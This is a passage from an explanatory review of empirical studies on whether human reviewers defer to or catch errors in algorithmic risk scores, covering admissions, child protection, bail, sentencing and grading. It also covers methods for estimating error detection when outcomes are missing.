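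The experiment took place at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and wanted another signal to help officers divide their attention. Lee and colleagues trained both models to predict the university's past decisions, one using the previous year's applicants and the other using those of the previous two years. In a check on past applicants, the models ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% and 87.8% of the time. Yet they assigned different bands on the 1-to-10 scale to 14,305 of the 19,545 new applicants (73.2%), and these differences averaged about two bands.

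Take an applicant whom Model 1 places in band 7 and Model 2 in band 4. Whether the officer sees the 7 or the 4 depends only on chance, so any systematic difference in admission rates across many such applicants must come from the score on display. The results were:

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
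| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 points |

The combined estimate is 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, for a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one point. This is strong evidence against officers simply following the score. But one point is large relative to the admission rate. Officers who saw the lower score admitted about 4.0% of these applicants, so the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, though the interval excludes a doubling.

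Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, so a simple comparison would have given a very different impression. Lee and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the scores were "consequential inputs", but it isn't good evidence of that, because they had trained the models to imitate the university's decisions. Applicants with high scores would have been admitted more often even if no officer had looked at a score.

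Another worry is that most of the disagreements concerned applicants in the middle bands, whom officers nearly always reject whatever the score. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. Officers admitted about 9% of them. The average effect was again about half a point, but the margin of error, roughly calculated from the published rates, is about two points either way, so this estimate is less precise than the one for all disagreements.

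If officers relied on the score, its effect should grow as the models move further apart. The effect was about −0.5 points when the models were one band apart, 1.2 at two bands, 2.4 at three, 0.4 at four and −4.3 at five. These figures come from the paper's admission rates, because some of the underlying effects it prints have the opposite sign to the one those rates imply. The rise over the first three steps looks a little like deference, but the large negative effect at five bands does not fit that explanation. Only 462 applicants were in the five-band group, and selecting the favourable gaps after seeing the results can make noise look like a pattern. The rise is worth testing in another experiment, but these results don't establish that officers deferred to the score.

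The experiment has limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored differences of a band or two. In the second case, they might still defer heavily to a model that moved an applicant from 2 to 9. The experiment also doesn't show what would have happened with no score, since every application carried one. Finally, the estimate measures the effect of displaying a score, whether or not officers looked at it. If they looked at it for only half the applications, the upper limit of 1.1 points would become about 2.1 for those applications.

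### Access that depends on the time of day

Organisations often refuse to randomise, so researchers look for accidents that approximate randomisation. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a glitch that showed child protection staff in Allegheny County some miscalculated scores. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that child protection teams could see a score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

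The teams decide whether to screen in a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending it on for assessment or investigation. Each team has a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers, and discusses up to four reports in an hour. From December 2021, the lead supervisor in a morning session could see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted probability that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model uses the family's history but not the new allegation, so a team can have good reasons to act on a report with a low score.

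After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. This 11-point gap is not a reliable measure of the score's effect, because the two sessions received different cases. For example, very low-risk cases made up 30% of the afternoon's work and 27% of the morning's. Morning teams may also have screened in more cases before the launch.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the gap after the launch with the gap before it. Suppose the rates before the launch had been 50% in the morning and 36% in the afternoon, a gap of 14 points. The gap after the launch was 11, so the score's effect would be 11 − 14 = −3 points. The morning rate would still be higher, but the score would have lowered it. The method assumes the gap would have stayed at 14 without the score. It fails if something else changed in only one session, such as a new rota that moved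 the strictest supervisors to afternoons.

Haim and Vaithianathan present difference-in-differences as their method, but they did not have the data to carry it out properly. The timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions before the launch, and in their discussion of limitations they call the design "impossible to implement". Adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the kind of report helps, but their estimates may still include a permanent difference between mornings and afternoons.

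The county's records contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each of them one child named in one report. The main estimate uses 22,792 of these. Before any adjustment, having the score available lowered the screening-in rate by 3.6 points (standard error 1.1), from a rate of 47.3%. A separate analysis of 6,845 observations estimates the effect of using the score. With all their adjustments, the estimates by risk category come to:

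| Risk category | Effect of having the score available | Effect of using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | −9.1 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| High | +4.8 points | −4.2 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | −1.7 points |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude from these and similar estimates that the score made teams screen in fewer low-risk cases and did not affect higher-risk ones. Small effects on low-risk cases are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. With all the adjustments, the estimated effect of availability on very low-risk cases has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The claim about higher-risk cases is also doubtful, because the effect of availability on high-risk cases differs from its effect on very low-risk ones by 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.2, in the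 direction expected from a high score.

They also report that the score moved screened-in cases towards the less formal of the county's two tracks, but their availability estimates conflict with this. Among very low-risk cases, the share that teams sent to the informal track fell by 4.9 percentage points (standard error 2.2), while the share sent for formal investigation hardly changed.

The estimates for using the score need more caution, because supervisors were free to ignore it. After the launch, teams consulted it for 4,424 observations. That is 75% of the 5,864 observations from morning sessions, assuming nobody consulted it in the afternoon. Dividing the unadjusted effect of −3.6 points by 0.75 gives an effect of −4.8 points for seeing the score. But this calculation is valid only if the score was the only relevant difference between the groups, and the balance of cases shows that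 it was not. Haim and Vaithianathan are cautious about their own version of the method for the same reason.

The researchers write that the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. They publish no estimates for separate periods, so it is hard to judge how quickly the effects faded. They suggest that staff may have learned to ignore the score or absorbed its lessons, or that its predictions became less accurate. If staff absorbed its lessons, the gap between sessions with and without the score would have shrunk even as the score's influence spread. Caseworkers and supervisors signed up for sessions as their schedules allowed, so someone could learn from the score in the morning and apply the lesson that afternoon in a session without it.

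### Before and after a score arrives

When an organisation gives all its reviewers a score on the same day, the obvious comparison is with decisions made before that day. Kentucky's bail reform is a well-studied case. Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that judges there could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. From June 2011 they had to consider it, and a new policy recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk.

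Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* studied the reform with what Albright calls interrupted time series methods. The researcher measures the trend before a change, projects it forward, and treats any departure from it as the effect. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. According to a briefing from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose from 63% to 67%. Releases without bail can rise more than total releases because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have posted it.

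The design assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is a strong assumption in Kentucky, where Albright also had to account for changes in arrests. The assumption becomes harder to defend as the years pass, so the fading is less certain than the initial jump. Still, a three-month trial would have detected the jump but not the fading.

A comparison group can account for changes that affected everyone. Albright compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the policy added no recommendation. By that comparison, decisions not to require money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. This is a relative increase, so it isn't comparable with Stevenson's 13 percentage points.

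### Cases just above and just below a threshold

Kentucky's rules also allow a narrower comparison. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores of 0 to 5 points are low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are very similar, but after June 2011 the policy recommended leniency only for those with 13. A researcher using a regression discontinuity design estimates how much decisions change at the threshold and attributes the jump to whatever else changes there.

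This design works only if nothing else relevant changes at the cutoff. In Kentucky, the risk level that judges saw also changed there, from "moderate" to "high". The design would also fail if staff could move a case across the cutoff, for example by leaving out an old missed court date.

To account for the change of label, Albright subtracted the jump that existed before the policy. In an invented example, judges waived money bail for 30% of defendants with 13 points and 25% of those with 14 before the policy, and for 42% and 27% after it. The jump grew from 5 percentage points to 15, so the recommendation would account for 10. But the policy also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so part of the growth could come from the label. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright looked at the threshold between low and moderate risk,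 where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She found that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the upper threshold.

She also examined defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges can have learned little from the risk level about people so obviously low-risk, yet the rate of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points. Together, these results are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same. This may partly explain why the college admissions scores, which carried no recommendation, had so little effect, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

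Haim and Vaithianathan tried a similar comparison with the colours on the child protection screen. The county attached no official action to the colours, but a supervisor might easily read red as an instruction to investigate. They found no effect at most of the four boundaries between categories. Crossing from orange (high risk) to red (very high risk) increased screening in and formal investigation. Crossing from very low to low risk reduced screening in, which is hard to explain and suggests that some of these results may be due to chance.

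Their comparison also used cases up to 10 percentage points of predicted risk either side of each boundary, because narrower ranges contained too few cases. At the 73% boundary for red, that meant fitting lines to cases with predicted risks from 63% to 83%. Cases at opposite ends of that range are not closely comparable, so the result depends on how well the lines fit.

Even a precise estimate of zero effect at every boundary would not show that teams ignored the score. If they relied on the number and not the colour, their decisions would change gradually as the score rose, and the method would find no jump.

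## Whether reviewers notice wrong scores

Researchers can hide a score or swap it for another to see how much it affects decisions, but this doesn't show whether reviewers resist the score when it is wrong. To find that out, researchers need cases where they know the score was wrong. They can study a live system that has malfunctioned or plant errors themselves.

Accidental scoring errors let researchers observe real work by reviewers who don't know that anyone will study their decisions. But researchers can't choose which cases the errors affect. If the errors affect mainly one kind of case, researchers may mistake a difference between cases for an effect of the wrong scores. Researchers who plant errors can assign them at random and set their size and direction, but they usually have to use an invented task where bad decisions harm nobody.

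### How the Allegheny scores went wrong

One accident happened at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimated how likely each child named in a call was to be placed outside the home by the authorities, and how likely someone was to call about the child again. The tool converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the call also carried a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

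The tool took its inputs from county databases in real time, and some queries wrongly returned zero. For example, it might count none of a family's three earlier investigations and display a 12 instead of an 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one.

Other mismatches arose because the recalculation used later records, and by then the county might have identified a different person as the alleged abuser. In those cases the displayed score may have been correct given what anyone knew during the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes affected the scores much less than the first cause did.

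They left out calls without a score, calls the county was legally required to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, since staff had no decision to make. This left 11,802 calls. In 2022 the same researchers published a reanalysis of 10,946 calls made after the launch. The displayed score was too low in 53% of these calls, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, although most of the errors were small. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it, and it appeared on 41 calls that should not have. The accident therefore provides far more evidence about omission errors than about commission errors.

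### What the call screeners did

In the 2020 paper, staff screened in 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of wrongly flagged ones. They therefore rejected 34% of flags overall and 43% of wrong flags, the latter being their error detection rate for this kind of mistake. The difference is only weak evidence that staff notice wrong flags. If the 57% comes from about as many calls as the 41 in the reanalysis, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%, which includes 66%.

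The evidence on scores that were too low comes from many more calls. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had followed the score blindly, they would have screened in both groups at the same rate. Among the families screened in, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

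This comparison shows that staff don't follow the score blindly, but they may still partly defer to it. Suppose that staff who saw correct scores would investigate 80% of families with an 18 and 30% of families with a 12. Now suppose a glitch shows a 12 for all of them, and staff investigate 60% of the first group and still 30% of the second. These rates are much like the real figures, yet the wrong score has led staff to pass over 20 more of every 100 high-risk families than they would have with correct scores.

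A better test compares families with the same recalculated score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for calls that should have carried a flag. Staff screened in these calls at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the glitch had affected calls at random, this would be strong evidence that the low scores did not mislead staff.

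### The 2022 reanalysis

The errors weren't random, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict their size from other information about each call much better than chance. The reanalysis therefore used a regression that compares calls with the same recalculated score and adjusts for the month, the type of allegation and the member of staff. They ran it once for the decision to investigate and once for whether the family later received services or the county reopened an earlier case.

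The odds that staff would screen in a call were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. These families were probably at higher risk than even their recalculated scores implied, since it is hard to see how a falsely low score could make staff more likely to investigate. The second regression supports this explanation. Among families screened in, the odds of services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high for those with underestimated scores as for those with correct scores. If so, equal rates of investigation are no longer evidence that the low scores did no harm, because staff might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

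De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff avoided errors of omission, but one of their estimates suggests that staff made some. Among calls with the same recalculated score and the same direction of error, a missing flag lowered the odds of investigation by about 20%. Staff screened in 77% of all the calls that should have carried a flag. A 20% fall in the odds would lower that rate to about 73%, or roughly 80 fewer investigations across the 1,958 calls with missing flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues add this estimate to the one for low scores and point out that the sum is positive. The sum measures whether staff investigated these calls more often than correctly scored ones, so it does not show that the missing flag made no difference.

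The reanalysis reports a slight tendency towards automation bias when flags were displayed wrongly. A wrong flag, together with the inflated score that usually came with it, multiplied the odds of investigation by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance of investigation to about 71%. Families whom staff screened in under a wrong flag were also less likely than similar families to receive services or have an earlier case reopened, so some of these investigations were probably unnecessary. Only 41 calls had a wrong flag, and the odds estimate has a p-value of 0.02, which misses the researchers' own threshold of 0.01.

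The two papers seem to disagree about these flags because they make different comparisons. The 2020 paper compares wrongly flagged calls with all flagged calls, and finds that staff rejected the wrong flags somewhat more often. The reanalysis compares wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag, and finds that staff investigated the flagged ones more often. Both findings can be true if staff have some ability to recognise a wrong flag but still defer to it. Some staff may also have investigated just to avoid asking a supervisor.

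An average can also hide differences between families. After the launch, staff screened in 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, the same 9-point gap as before. If the county had selected calls for investigation solely by highest displayed score, the gap would have been 15 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed recommendations more closely for one group than for the other, but had too few cases to estimate whether staff corrected wrong scores equally often for both.

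### Noticing an error or reading the file

Staff may have corrected for wrong scores without suspecting a fault in the software. A call screener who ignores the score and reads the family's history will make decisions that match the recalculated score better than the displayed one, because the recalculated score draws on the same history. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not.

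That would still protect families, but it makes the result depend on what else staff could see. While the tool was reading zeros, staff could open the county's data system and find the correct records. A loan officer has no correct record to check if the officer and the model both rely on a bank database that lists the wrong income for an applicant. Many of the Allegheny staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. The result may not hold for people who have always worked with one.

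The recalculated score is also an incomplete measure of a child's risk, because it leaves out the new allegation. Suppose a teacher reports a serious new injury in a family with no history. The screener may be right to investigate even if the correct score is 3. But if the glitch raised that score to 9, her decision would count in the study as possible deference to an inflated score. Whether staff later decided to offer services is a partial check, but only for families they chose to investigate.

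Staff screened in 65% of the calls that qualified for a flag before the launch and 77% afterwards. The rate after the launch was about the same whether or not the flag appeared, so the flag itself can't explain most of the increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that most of these calls still had fairly high displayed scores, or that the tool made staff pay more attention to family history. In the second case, the tool would have changed how staff judged a call even when it showed the wrong score. The increase could also have come from an unrelated change at the hotline, although the researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the months just before the launch.

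### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Judges in Maryland sometimes received wrong sentencing recommendations because people filled in forms incorrectly. Before sentencing, a lawyer or probation agent scores the offence and the offender's record on a worksheet, then looks up a recommended range of months in a grid. The judge receives the worksheet but can sentence outside the range, and does so in more than half of cases. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 sentences that Maryland courts passed on men aged 18 to 35 between 2001 and 2004, and found errors in 10% of the recommendations.

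Bushway and colleagues compared each recommendation with the one the state's own grid gives for the facts on the worksheet. Most errors happened because someone copied the range from the wrong cell. Recommendations that were too low were off by about 18 months on average, and those that were too high by about 27 months. The average correct recommendation was 45 months. The researchers had assistants check the original paper forms so that they did not count mistakes clerks made when later typing up the data.

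They then divided each recommendation into its correct part and its mistaken part:

sentence = a × correct months + h × months added by mistake − l × months left out by mistake + other factors

The other factors include the defendant's age and race, the court, and whether he pleaded guilty. If judges ignored the worksheet or corrected its mistakes, h and l would both be zero, even though a might be large because judges and the grid agree about which crimes are serious. If judges followed the worksheet without checking it, h and l would both equal a. The estimates, in days of sentence per month of recommendation, were:

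| Offence | Each correct month | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11.8 days longer | About 6 days longer | About 6 days shorter |
| Violent | 21.5 days longer | 12.6 days longer | 21.7 days shorter |
| Property | About 13 days longer | No clear effect | No clear effect |

For a violent offence, a recommendation a year too high added about five months to the sentence, and one a year too low removed almost nine. Judges gave mistaken reductions as much weight as correct recommendations, but they gave mistaken increases about 40% less weight. In the peer-reviewed version, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) describe judges as apparently eager to follow the lower figure.

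Among violent cases that ended in a plea bargain, however, judges responded about equally to harsh and lenient mistakes. Most cases in these data ended in plea bargains, so the difference in how judges responded to the two kinds of mistake seems to come mainly from the minority that went to trial. The evidence that judges followed some mistakes is firmer than the evidence that they followed one kind more than the other.

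The errors seem closer to random than those from the Allegheny glitch. They were less common for offences that a court saw often, as one would expect of honest mistakes. Bushway and colleagues also found little connection between the seriousness of a case and the overall chance of an error. More serious cases did have more errors on the low side, but the formula already accounts for the correct recommendation. The lawyers may also have agreed on a sentence first and filled in the worksheet to match, which is more troubling because the sentence would then have caused the "mistake".

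To test their method, Bushway and colleagues took correct worksheets, split the recommendations at arbitrary points and treated one part as an error. Judges responded to the invented errors about as strongly as to the rest of the recommendation, so the method does not by itself make errors look less influential. The researchers argue that this also counts against the bargaining explanation, but the evidence is only indirect because they had no records of what the lawyers said to each other.

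Parole boards, which decide when a prisoner leaves, were a second chance to correct the mistake. Bushway and colleagues found no clear effect of the errors on time served for violent and property offences. For drug offences, each month added by mistake still kept a man in prison for about three extra days. Bushway and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they had data on time served for only about half of the sentences.

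Maryland's worksheet shows that experienced professionals can act on a wrong recommendation even when the facts that contradict it are on the same sheet of paper. Whether doing so counts as automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, depends on whether checking a 120-cell grid is a reasonable effort for a judge with a full docket. The worksheet is also not a statistical prediction, and judges may treat a colleague's arithmetic differently from a computer's output.

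### The same wrong mark with two labels

Neither accident can show whether people are worse at catching a machine's mistakes than a person's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by planting errors. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the other half that an AI system had. The 5 was too harsh for some of the work, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for other work, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

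| Proposed mark | Average distance with "colleague" label | Average distance with "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, work deserved 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, work deserved 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an AI system than when they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger, dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 points by the average gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no clear difference for the lenient error. The interval for that error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh error, but a direct test in the combined data found that the effect of the AI label depended on whether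 the error was harsh or lenient.

Teachers ended further from the deserved mark when the error was lenient than when it was harsh, whichever label they saw. The experiment can't show why. The proposed 5 may have led them to mark higher, or they may dislike giving anyone a 2. No group marked the work without a proposed mark, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label, not the effect of seeing a score.

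Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect for harsh marks to the AI's perceived ability. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after entering their marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit those marks.

The checklist made the task unusually easy, because anyone who read it could work out the deserved mark in a few seconds. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that real grading involves more ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue. They used the checklist so that a teacher who kept a wrong mark was probably reluctant to change it, not merely unable to see the problem. The experiment is therefore informative about teachers' willingness to override a mark, but it is a poor guide to how many errors they would find in a pile of essays.

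The three studies differ on which errors people let through. The Maryland judges gave more weight to lenient mistakes in violent cases, while in Greece people corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from AI. In Allegheny, deference was clearest for flags that wrongly called for an investigation. To find out whether its loan officers catch wrong scores, a bank should therefore test wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

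### Planting errors in real work

The Greek teachers had consented to take part, and no student received the marks they gave. In a live system, a planted error could hurt someone who never agreed to the test. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would not be ethically feasible to run a randomised field trial of wrong scores at a child abuse hotline. A screener who saw a falsely low score might leave a child in danger, and one who saw a falsely high score might send an investigator to a family that had done nothing wrong.

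Organisations can reduce the harm. A bank could plant errors in closed files and mix those files with live ones, so that no customer's loan depends on the answer. It could also tell its officers in advance that some files will be tests, without saying which, so that they can agree to the deception in general terms. But the planted files have to be convincing. The officer who interviewed the caterer would know at once if her application came back with a different score, and an officer who handles a closed file can't ring the applicant to ask about her contracts.

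A study needs more files when errors are rarer. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, a bank needs about 100 planted errors. If only one file in 100 contains an error, officers must review 10,000 files to see that many. Researchers therefore have a reason to plant errors much more often than they would occur in practice. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, half the advice was wrong.

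Signal detection theory shows how much this could distort the results. With one wrong score in ten, the loan reviewers in the earlier example would be most accurate if they caught only about 1% of the errors. If half of all scores were wrong, their best threshold for calling a score wrong would be much lower, and they would catch about 65%. Real reviewers probably adjust less than this, but a test with many wrong scores is still likely to overstate the share of errors they catch in practice.

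There is some indirect evidence that warnings make people more alert to AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples with AI advice. Of those told about possible AI errors, 93% later said they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not told. But participants who said they noticed errors may not have rejected them at the time, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. The experiment also didn't vary the number of errors, so it can't show how quickly people become suspicious when errors are frequent.

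Obvious errors cause a similar problem. If a bank shows its officers a 90% default probability on a spotless file, they will probably reject the score and may distrust the next twenty. The bank will learn little about whether they would notice a smaller error, such as a caterer's score rising from 8% to 14% because the software treated her winter income as her income for the whole year.

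## Judging whether a score was wrong when outcomes are missing or disputed

Researchers who plant errors already know which scores are wrong. To calculate its loan officers' error detection rate on real cases, a bank must first determine which scores were wrong, including those that nobody questioned.

Judging whether a score was wrong is hard for different reasons in different settings. A lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, though it can learn more by granting a few loans to applicants it would normally refuse. An investigation may prevent the harm that a score predicted, which makes the score look like a false alarm. Two moderators can know everything about a post and still disagree about whether the rules allow it, and collecting more posts won't settle what the rules mean.

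### Two hundred recommended refusals

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used bail to illustrate the difficulty lenders face. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls having the same problem as a consultant on small loans. He could look up whether a borrower repaid when officers had approved someone the model would have refused, but there was no repayment record to check when they had refused someone the model would have approved.

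Suppose a lender's score recommends refusing 200 applicants. Officers approve 40 of them anyway, and 30 repay. The lender counts a recommendation to refuse as wrong if the applicant would have repaid. This standard relies on hindsight, so a wrong recommendation doesn't show that anyone miscalculated the risk.

The lender knows of 30 wrong recommendations, and its officers caught all of them. It knows nothing about the other 160 applicants:

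| Assumption about the 160 refused applicants | Wrong recommendations | Share of the 200 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would have repaid | 30 | 15% | 100% |
| 75% would have repaid, like the 40 approved | 150 | 75% | 20% |
| All would have repaid | 190 | 95% | 16% |

An analyst who drops the cases without outcomes will report a detection rate of 100%, however many wrong refusals officers missed, because the only wrong refusals left in the data are the ones officers overrode.

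The 75% assumption is more sensible but probably too generous. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate. Among applicants with the same recorded details, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. The first condition fails if officers picked the 40 because of what they learned in interviews, and the second fails if they never approve anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

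When the score recommends approval, outcomes are missing only for the applicants officers refuse. Suppose the score recommends approving 800 other applicants, officers refuse 50 of them, and 60 of the remaining 750 default. The officers missed 60 errors and caught between 0 and 50, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so their detection rate is between 0% and 45%.

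The lender can still learn whether overriding the 200 refusals paid off. By overriding the score, the officers made 30 loans that customers repaid and 10 that they didn't. If the lender gained more from the 30 than it lost on the 10, the overrides paid off, however many errors the officers missed.

### Approving a few applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the refused applicants. Suppose the lender picks 20 of the 160 at random and 8 repay. If the same 40% rate holds for all 160, the officers missed 64 wrong refusals. They caught 30, so their detection rate is 30 ÷ (30 + 64), or about 32%.

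With only 20 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 22% to 61%, which puts the detection rate between 23% and 46%. Approving 80 applicants at random would narrow the detection range to roughly 27% to 38%, but at the same repayment rate the lender would have 48 defaults instead of 12. IBM Research (2021) treats such loans as an investment, in which the lender weighs the cost of learning now against better decisions later.

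The audit also shows that these officers chose their overrides better than chance. Of the 40 applicants they approved by overriding the score, 30 repaid, compared with about 19 if they had picked 40 of the 200 recommended refusals at random. But they still refused about two thirds of the applicants in that group who would have repaid.

The estimate holds only if the lender gives randomly approved borrowers the same terms as everyone else and pursues their late payments in the same way. Officers must also not become stricter because they expect anyone they refuse to be approved through the audit. A child protection hotline could hardly leave flagged calls uninvestigated at random. A benefits office can more easily check the documents behind a random sample of unflagged requests, which would reveal omission errors that nobody would otherwise find.

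### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Some lenders already run something close to an experiment, because they assign applicants to officers by rota and some officers approve far more loans than others. Suppose strict and lenient officers each received 200 applicants whom the score recommended refusing. The lenient officers approved 120 of theirs, and 66 of those repaid. Anywhere from none to all of the 80 people they refused might also have repaid, so between 66 and 146 of their 200 applicants would repay if given loans.

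Because applicants were assigned to officers by chance, about the same number of the strict officers' applicants would repay. The strict officers' detection rate is therefore between 30 ÷ 146 and 30 ÷ 66, or 21% to 45%, before allowing for sampling error. The lender can calculate this range without deliberately making random loans.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022) uses bounds of this kind. The bounds allow for officers who have different information about applicants and different preferences. They require that applicants be assigned to officers at random and that officers affect repayment only through the lending decision. An officer who calls her borrowers before each payment is due would violate the second requirement.

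A more precise answer requires a stronger assumption, that the lenient officers would approve everyone the strict ones would. In that case, their 80 extra approvals brought 36 extra repayments, so 45% of these borderline applicants repaid. The assumption fails if, for example, the strict officers approve some caterers whom the lenient ones would reject. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used this approach at a British lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. They found bias against immigrant and older applicants when they measured long-run profit but not when they measured short-run default, so researchers who use this approach still have to choose which outcome to judge decisions by.

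Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with the loans approved by the most lenient officer, because she leaves the fewest outcomes missing. The researcher removes the loans that the model rates riskiest until the approval rate matches a stricter officer's, then compares the defaults. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.8% without jailing more people.

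Rambachan objects that pooling the judges assumes they have the same aims and private information. His test examines each judge separately. In lending, suppose an officer approves a group of restaurant owners, 30% of whom default, and refuses some florists, at most 22% of whom would have defaulted. Good private information can't explain this. An officer who used it well would approve people below some level of risk and refuse people above it, so the people she approved couldn't be riskier on average than the people she refused.

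She might, however, prefer lending to restaurants. The researcher must therefore specify which characteristics may affect the decision-maker's preferences and which may count only as evidence of risk. Without such an assumption, and without informative bounds on the missing outcomes, Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions could be free of mistakes. Using both, he estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court.

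That finding concerns judges' predictions, not wrong scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang address more directly whether reviewers catch errors in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. The invented loan officers, by contrast, chose their overrides well but made too few of them.

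### What random display can recover

The lender can get different evidence by hiding the score from officers. Suppose it does this for another 200 applicants, chosen at random from those the score would recommend refusing. Officers approve 70 of them, of whom 45 repay and 25 default. When officers could see the score, they approved 40, of whom 30 repaid and 10 defaulted.

About the same number of people in each group would repay a loan if they got one. So if 15 fewer repaid when officers saw the score, the officers must have wrongly refused 15 more people. The lender can't tell which 15, or how many people were wrongly refused altogether, but it knows that showing the score prevented 15 good loans and 15 bad ones.

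Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the general result that randomizing whether reviewers see the score identifies the difference between their error rates with and without it, even when neither rate can be known. The method requires that the score affect the outcome only through the decision. It fails if, for example, an officer tells a borrower that the computer rated her poorly and she works harder to repay as a result.

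In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment for a random subset of cases. His decisions on cash bail matched the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when he saw it and 69.9% when he didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some of his decisions, but it did not significantly improve his error rate.

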